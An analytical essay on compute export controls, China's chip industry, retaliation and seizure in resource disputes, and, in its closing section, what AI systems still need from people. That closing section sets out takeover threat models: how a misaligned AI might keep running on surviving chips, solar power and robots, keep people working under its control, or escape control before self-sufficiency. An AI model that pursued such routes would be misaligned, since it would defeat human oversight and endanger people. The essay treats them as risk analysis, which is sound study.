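Chinese chips are harder to use for training models than for running them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to buggy and poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

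Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to be used to train AI models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

Chinese chips can also help with training indirectly. Suppose a company has 100 Nvidia chips and needs 60 of them to serve customers. If it serves those customers with Ascend chips instead, it can use all 100 Nvidia chips for research rather than 40. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, makes this argument in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

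Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting many more of them. Its newest system joins up to 8,192, while Nvidia's joins 72 in a rack. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's strongest area, but chips at opposite ends of the system share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much that matters.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's computers could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's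 largest AI data centre.

The comparison shows how much computing China can put in one place, not its total. The site also uses a lot of electricity for the computing it provides. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power used by its computers at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts even with cooling included. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a smaller handicap than the shortage of chips.

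### Needing less computing power

The other slow way to escape the leverage of export controls is to get the same result from fewer chips. Engineers can divide a model into many parts and use only a few of them for each token, or store earlier results, as DeepSeek does. They can also train a small model to do what once took a large one.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. These are costs of running models, and they fell partly because chips got cheaper, so 13-fold a year probably overstates the gain from better algorithms alone.

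Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10. Finding serious software flaws without human help takes 100 units today, so only the leader can do it. Both sides learn about new algorithms at once, and these cut the computing power needed 13-fold a year.

| | Needed to find the flaws | What the leader's 100 units are worth in today's terms | What the follower's 10 units are worth |
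|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| After 6 months | 28 | 361 | 36 |
| After 1 year | 7.7 | 1,300 | 130 |
| After 2 years | 0.6 | 16,900 | 1,690 |

The follower gets the ability after just under 11 months. But by then the leader can do things that would have taken about 1,000 units at the start, and its advantage is still tenfold. Better algorithms therefore make it harder to keep any fixed capability from the follower, but not to keep the follower behind the leader.

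A bigger gap in computing power adds surprisingly little delay. With a hundredfold gap, the follower would wait 21 or 22 months, only 11 more than with a tenfold gap. Slower progress in reducing the computing power required makes a much bigger difference. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a tenfold gap would delay the follower by 25 months.

The leader can add to the delay by keeping its methods secret. Chinese labs often publish theirs, which helps their rivals. For example, the software DeepSeek released for Ascend chips also runs on Nvidia's. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that algorithms that need less memory would ease Nvidia's memory shortage as well as Huawei's.

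### Learning from a stronger model

Chinese companies can also learn from American models without owning them. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. An American lab may have tried several expensive ways of teaching a model to solve a kind of problem before one worked, and a company that trains on the finished model's solutions avoids the cost of the failed attempts.

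The customer uses the stronger model without possessing it, as with a rented chip, because the model stays on the American company's computers. The company can block a suspicious account, but the customer keeps the answers it has already collected and can open another account.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

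People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the more of the progress is due to distillation, the less credit Chinese developers get for it.

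Distillation threatens the leader's position more directly than better algorithms do, because the follower can copy from each new model as soon as customers can use it. But the follower can't copy a model that the leader hasn't released, and it still needs chips to train and run its own models.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Restrictions on finished chips give China more reason to build its own, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory make that harder. Critics say the controls gave China the push it needed, and supporters reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway, but each side describes only part of what happened.

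The limits on Nvidia's sales protected Huawei from its strongest competitor, much as the blockade kept Chilean nitrate out of Germany. They also helped Huawei improve its software, because Chinese labs that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips had to run more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei learned what to fix from the faults they found. Epoch AI thinks this process could reinforce itself, though it is still at an early stage because the labs continue to choose Nvidia when they can.

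The restrictions on machines and memory made it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The leading Ascend chip of 2025 contained silicon from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through a shell company, and memory from South Korea. Without controls, Huawei could have kept buying both openly. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made competing with Nvidia "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

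Some of the effort began before the chip controls of 2022. Huawei first released its AI chip software in 2018. China is also replacing foreign machines that it can still buy. In March 2026, the Chinese company Naura unveiled a machine for bonding stacked chips, although American rules don't restrict sales of such machines. That fits a policy of pursuing self-sufficiency with or without controls, but Naura may also have expected new ones.

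The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without them. For rare earths, Alfaro and colleagues could compare more and less exposed industries, but the chip controls apply to one country, whose government was subsidising chipmakers at the same time.

Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond individual chips to a wafer. These machines are unrestricted, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. This is weak evidence that Chinese companies are investing in the methods still open to them, as one would expect if controls steer invention. But Besi's total orders also more than doubled over the year, so some of the rise may come from a general boom in stacked chips.

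We can set an upper limit on how much the controls have increased China's own chip production so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so those chips would equal three million H100s. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, its 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than a third of that. The comparison assumes that China would have bought three million H200s, which its government showed no sign of wanting in 2026.

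The Council on Foreign Relations overstates Huawei's weakness when it says even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia makes in 2026.

So far the controls have probably slowed China's chip production more than they have sped it up. Huawei already sells all it can make, so extra demand can't raise its output until it gets more memory and better machines. This could change around 2030, when the factories China is now building for guaranteed customers should be producing in volume.

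### How far behind China was in late 2026

The gap in computing power is smaller if one counts all the chips China can use, not just new ones. Huawei makes about a twenty-fifth as much new computing power as Nvidia, but China also uses imported and rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all. If that is right, the rest of the world had about seven times as much at the end of 2025.

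The gap in chip quality is three to four years and is growing in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on paper in 2027, up from about seven times in 2026.

The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. The estimate compares only released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released.

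The controls may account for only part of the seven-month lag. By the rough calculation in the previous section, China would have had 1.6 to 2 times as much computing power without them. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls 13-fold a year, that difference amounts to two to three months. If the computing power needed falls only threefold a year, the difference amounts to five to eight months, which could be the whole lag.

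A country can match its rival's models and still have less capacity to use them. If two countries have equally good models but one has seven times the computing power, that country can run seven times as many copies to write software, do research or look for weaknesses in the other's computers.

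## Retaliation and seizure: what a stronger target can do to the controller

Smuggling, domestically made chips and better algorithms help China cope with American export controls, but they do little to make the United States lift them. A target can also put pressure on the controller. China did this in 2025 by holding back rare earths, and the United States withdrew several restrictions later that year.

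A target can put pressure on a controller in three ways:

- Counter-leverage: it withholds something the controller needs, such as a mineral.
- Punishment through another channel: it uses tariffs, bombs, blacklists or anything else that hurts, whether or not this has any connection with the resource.
- Seizure: it takes the resource, by invading or by using the law.

The controller keeps its leverage only if it can withstand the retaliation the target is able and willing to carry out. Suppose the target loses 30 units a year from a cut-off, and retaliates in a way that makes the controller lose 40 a year and the target itself lose another 5. If the controller gives in after losing 60 in total and the target after losing 100, the controller can hold out for 18 months and the target for nearly three years. The controller therefore gives in first, even if nobody smuggles or replaces any of the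 resource.

The threat of seizure limits what the controller can demand. Suppose the resource is worth 30 a year to the target, or 600 in today's money at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and an attack would cost 200. If the resource would survive intact, the target would pay at most 10 a year before preferring to attack, because paying 10 a year forever also costs 200 in today's money. If the attack would destroy half of the resource's value, seizure would cost 500, including the 300 in lost value, and the target would pay up to 25 a year before preferring to attack.

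| Share of the resource's value left after seizure | Most the controller can demand each year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 75% | 17.5 |
| 50% | 25 |
| A third or less | 30 |

In the last row, an attack isn't worth its cost, so the only limit is what the target would lose by going without.

### China's rare earths and the truce of 2025

In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China raised its own tariffs and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It issued few licences at first, and carmakers had small stocks. In May, Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

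The two governments cut their tariffs that month, but licences were still slow to arrive. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software, ethane and jet engine parts to China. In June it agreed to lift those restrictions in return for faster licences. In July it let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as part of the deal over magnets.

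At the end of September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own. Ten days later China announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, he dropped that threat, halved another tariff and suspended the new blacklist rule for a year. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans.

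China kept the licences it had introduced in April. On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of the October controls ran out, it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the United States also formalised its side of the extension. *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that China also extended until 27 January a separate suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States.

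Rare earths seem to have helped China more against new American restrictions than against old ones. The United States kept its main chip controls, although it allowed H200 sales a few weeks after the October truce, partly because of Nvidia's lobbying. The American rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026, and five days later China extended its suspension of gallium export restrictions instead of retaliating. China can still threaten every couple of months to end the truce.

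### Nexperia: taking half a company

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In 2025 it made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Europe, and sent about 70 per cent of the chips to China for packaging.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court soon suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under an administrator. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda and other carmakers ran short of chips within weeks.

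China began to exempt chips for civilian use after Trump and Xi's meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the court ruling stayed in force, and Nexperia's Dutch managers had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Some of that fall may be due to accounting, since a parent company that loses control of a subsidiary usually stops counting its sales.

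Dutch legal control over Nexperia's head office did not extend to its factory in China. Chinese authorities could use the law to block the factory's exports, but not to supply it with European wafers. Each half of the company is now trying to operate without the other. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Nexperia's Dutch company demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and others in November 2026, alleging that they had built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies the allegations. The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in Chinese courts or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order has no legal force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

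### Suez, 1956

In 1956 about two-thirds of Europe's oil came through the Suez Canal. A company owned mostly by British and French shareholders ran the canal until 26 July, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company and offered to compensate its shareholders. A week earlier, the United States had withdrawn its offer to help pay for a dam on the Nile.

British and French leaders doubted that Egypt could run the canal without the foreign pilots who guided ships through it. The company withdrew those pilots in September. Egypt hired others, and traffic continued.

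On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which then bombed Egyptian airfields and landed troops at the canal's northern end. The Egyptian army couldn't stop them, but Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. Syrian soldiers blew up pumping stations on an oil pipeline to the Mediterranean, and Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France.

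Britain and France had captured part of the canal but could not ship oil through it, so Britain now needed American oil and dollars to pay for it. President Eisenhower, whom the British had deceived about the attack, withheld help with both until Britain agreed to leave. Britain lost about $280 million of its reserves in November. The last British and French troops left in December, the canal reopened the following spring, and Egypt kept it.

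### Hormuz, 2026

Before 2026, about a fifth of the oil the world uses passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Wood (2026) points out in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* that pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can replace only part of that. Iran's war with the United States and Israel has closed the strait to normal commercial traffic since 28 February 2026.

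A ceasefire renewed in June broke down, and Iran resumed attacking ships that it accused of crossing without its permission. The United States has blockaded Iran's ports since July. In August, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped, and the United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026). By September, the American navy had been protecting tankers for months (Oman Observer, *Attacks keep the Strait of Hormuz in a lethal stalemate*, 2026). Attacks then increased, with more in October and November than in any earlier month of the war (ABC News, *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level*, 2026).

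It is hard to tell how far Iran has closed the strait. By early December, about eight ships a day were crossing with their tracking transponders on, 6 per cent of the pre-war level of about 138, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But many tankers cross with transponders off, often under naval escort. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that crude exports through the strait were only about 40 per cent below their pre-war level in early October.

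American forces are far stronger than Iran's, but escorts have to stop nearly every attack because a few successful ones are enough to keep most shipowners away. Iran's leverage comes at the expense of its own exports, which the blockade stops. So far both sides have chosen to accept their losses. According to *US could 'administer' the Strait of Hormuz* (Hilotin, 2026), a report for Congress listed American-led administration of the strait as a possible outcome. That would be a form of seizure, but the United States would still have to protect every tanker from drones and missiles launched from the Iranian coast.

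### A supplier against its own government

A company has less protection than a state when it tries to set terms for its own government. American military and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

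Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to agree. He said the Pentagon had "many other vendors", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have been close to seizure by law.

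Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that already relied on them, like the Pentagon, up to six months to do so. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and in March he formally designated it a risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argues that no company should have a veto over military operations. Officials feared that Anthropic, which trains each new version of Claude, could build in limits that made the model fail during a mission. They also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding.

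Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates basic rights. It also points out that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it argues that the government punished it for its views.

The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair process, and that the law covered sabotage by adversaries. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

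On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both opinions. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive, and that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberate subversion. Under the majority's reading, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

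On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had little leverage, since the Pentagon expected to replace Claude within six months and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the Pentagon didn't get the concession it wanted, and the government still wanted Anthropic's best work. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

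### What protected weaker controllers

Egypt survived the 1956 invasion largely because the stronger countries disagreed. American leaders feared that backing the invasion would push Arab countries towards the Soviet Union, and Britain needed American money. A weaker controller can't count on such disagreement. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the United States at first tried to mediate, but two years later it helped Britain organise a coup against the Iranian prime minister.

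Iran also shows how hard it can be to run a seized asset without its staff. British technicians left in 1951, the large oil companies refused to buy from Iran, and its exports almost stopped. Egypt needed only a couple of hundred pilots for the canal and could hire them elsewhere, and ships had to use the canal whoever owned it. Nexperia is closer to the Iranian case, because each half of the company needs the other's factories.

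The ability to destroy a resource protects it only if the attacker can't repair the damage soon. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies that winter to get more, and retreating oil workers wrecked wells and refineries. Output in 1942 was about 40 per cent of its 1940 level, but by 1943 it had recovered to about three-quarters. American submarines later kept much of the oil from reaching Japan by sinking tankers, which the Dutch couldn't have done alone.

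Allies can share the losses from retaliation as well as help in a fight. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, advise governments to hold their leverage within allied coalitions and use it as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. This approach gives the target less reason to retaliate or build a substitute. But relying on an ally can also leave a government dependent on that ally's relations with the target. The Dutch government got its relief over Nexperia mainly because the United States and China had made a truce.

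The courts have partly protected Anthropic. But they can protect a controller only from a target that obeys them, so they can't protect one in most disputes between states.

### Does its chip industry protect Taiwan?

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Many people call this a "silicon shield". They argue that China won't attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs them even more.

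China would gain little from capturing the factories, because they rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of engineers who might flee. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. That puts them in the bottom row of the seizure table, where an attacker would lose more than it gained.

But the table assumes that the attacker wants the resource. China's government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would deter a government that wanted chips, but perhaps not one that wanted the island.

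China might even gain relative to the United States if the factories stopped. TSMC's Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's AI chips, while Huawei's come increasingly from the mainland. A war that closed TSMC's factories would cut off most of the American supply of new AI chips but much less of Huawei's. American export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from these factories, because China has less to lose if it already can't buy the best chips. It would still lose the chips it smuggles and rents, along with the huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips its electronics factories use. An invasion would also expose China to sanctions and a blockade, which would do it great harm whatever happened to TSMC.

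The fact that China hasn't invaded Taiwan is weak evidence that Taiwan's chip industry deters it. China also didn't invade in the decades before TSMC became the world's leading chipmaker, and landing an army across more than 100 kilometres of sea would be difficult in any case. The war with Iran began even though the amount of oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz was well known.

The American half of the argument is stronger, since losing TSMC would cripple Nvidia and Apple. But this dependence also gives the United States a reason to move production home, and it has subsidised TSMC's new factories in Arizona. TSMC expects them to provide about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity once all are finished. The United States would still rely on Taiwan for most of its best chips, but it would have less to lose.

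## What AI systems still need from people, and for how long

AI systems depend on Taiwan's chip factories as much as the United States does. If an AI pursued its own goals against people's wishes, people could in principle withhold the electricity, repairs and new chips it needs. That leverage would last only until machines could do all the work of providing these things, or the AI found enough people willing to do it.

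### What keeps an AI running

An AI model is software, which is quick to copy. Running it takes a lot of physical work, and people still do much of it:

- Electricity: people run power stations, supply them with fuel and repair the lines.
- Cooling and connections: pumps, fans and cables wear out, and technicians replace them.
- Chips: the factories need machines, memory and chemicals from several countries, and engineers to keep everything working.
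- Materials: miners dig up very pure quartz for silicon, and ships and lorries carry it to the next stage.
- Tacit knowledge: engineers learn a lot about particular machines on the job and never write it down.

The inputs AI systems need can't replace one another. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls the stages of chip production "non-interchangeable", so extra lithography machines wouldn't make up for a shortage of memory. Companies can install computers fairly quickly, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), but power grids, substations and cooling systems take much longer to expand.

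Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, and concluded that developing them without human help would probably take more than a century. The estimate is weak evidence because it came from asking language models to rate how hard each technology would be. In four of five trials the models rated the task hardest for AI alone in space, but in the fifth they rated that case easiest. Yamakawa also warned against trusting such predictions too much.

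### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that such an AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or make spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains that exist.

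An AI might work out how to maintain itself without people, but it couldn't be sure without practising. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than an AI lying about its intentions. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive.

Readers of the post, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, objected that an AI able to kill everyone without warning would probably have foreseen the problem and made itself independent first. They added that it could also keep some people alive to do the work, build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn repairs, or find a simpler way to make chips. Electron beams, for example, can already draw very fine circuits without ASML's machines, though too slowly for commercial mass production.

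An AI could keep running on existing chips for some time after factories stopped making new ones. Suppose chips last exactly six years and factories had doubled their output every year before stopping. Just over half of the working chips would be less than a year old when production stopped, so about half would still work five years later. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that one company's chips could do the work of roughly 7 million people, so even half of those chips could run many AIs.

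Electricity would run out much sooner, since most grids would probably fail within days or weeks without staff. But an AI with a few working robots could run some chips on solar power. If a 400-watt panel averages 60 watts over the year, an H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts would need about 23 panels, plus batteries for the night. A small group of AIs might keep running this way while trying to rebuild, as long as their robots could repair one another.

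Killing everyone today would therefore be a reckless gamble for an AI with long-term goals, but the AI could avoid that risk by taking control and keeping people working.

### The stages before self-sufficiency

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose self-sufficient AI as a milestone. She defines AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. At first they could grow by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine, build factories and find new sources of energy.

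Reaching this milestone depends on what people let AI do as well as on what it can do. If people still build and maintain all the power stations, for instance, an AI that is able to do that work with robots may not have enough robots when it needs them. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

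In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra described three stages of automation that apply to any industry. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day with people and AI working together, and 5 a day with people alone. If it makes nothing without people, its AI hasn't reached the first stage, adequacy. If it makes 2 a day without them, it has. At 10 a day the AI has reached parity, because losing the people would now reduce output less than losing the AI would. At 110 a day it has reached supremacy, because the factory makes more without people than with them. No major industry had reached even adequacy. Farm machines greatly increase harvests, but they would harvest nothing without people.

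Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power stations to chip factories. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Cotra's median dates for parity.

| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Very close, and perhaps already reached | Before parity |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
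| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | After parity |

A Redwood Research author expects research parity in early 2031 and production parity in late 2034, though the second date is for a harder milestone that also requires the ability to win wars.

Cotra's forecasts are not fully consistent. Production adequacy is roughly the same as bare self-sufficiency and has to come before parity, so her median date for parity implies at least a 50 per cent chance of self-sufficiency by mid-2032. Yet in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she described her forecast as a 50 per cent chance within ten years.

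### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Reporting on robots has made Lee cautious. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots made by the company Starship were delivering lunch. They worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and he suspects repairs and thin profits slowed their spread.

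Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far less dexterous than people, because the human hand has many touch sensors and very fine control. Cotra suspects that robots' AI limits them more than their bodies do, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

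Cotra mentions Google DeepMind videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong.

Lee considers repair an even bigger problem than dexterity. A human body can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked 24 hours a day in place of someone earning $30 an hour. At that rate, a robot that broke beyond repair after one week would have done only $5,040 worth of work.

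Because of these problems, Lee expects companies to keep using simpler machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as language models learned to code, hold conversations and write essays at around the same time.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. The slow spread of ammonia-making outside Germany somewhat supports his view. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that a shortage of workers is what limits the factories.

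Lee's example removes all the experts at once, but AI would probably take over gradually and could learn from them while they were still at work. Tacit knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden takeover than to steady automation.

Cotra also thinks AI might not need robots like today's. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a method like this, but thinks it could take decades. Neither has much evidence about this route, and slow progress in ordinary robotics wouldn't rule it out.

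### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates the number of robots that factories could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
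| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoid robot output is a poor guide to future growth. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any. Hands as complex as those Tesla is developing could triple the number each robot needs, which would cut the limit to about 170,000 robots a year. Better hands would make each robot more useful but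 slow the growth in the number of robots until suppliers caught up.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Denain and Rivière's estimates allow for a faster pace. If output reached 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million by about the end of 2033. Starting from 2 million a year, they would reach that total in early 2036. If output stayed at 10 million a year, it would take until about 2040. Many of the early robots might have broken by then. All these dates assume that robots become capable by the end of 2027.

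Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, include such robots and have AI direct the work. They argue that AI could first increase physical output by directing people. They roughly estimate that output could double from more productive workers, triple from better-run organisations and double again from more people doing manual work, or rise about tenfold in all. Fully automated factories could then double the number of robots about once a year. These are guesses, because nobody has yet seen an economy work like this, and each successive improvement could be smaller or slower.

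### Needing some people, but not everyone

An AI could escape human control well before it could survive without humans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a social media post in which the researcher David Dalrymple judged that human extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but that people might irrecoverably lose control of AI in one to five. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

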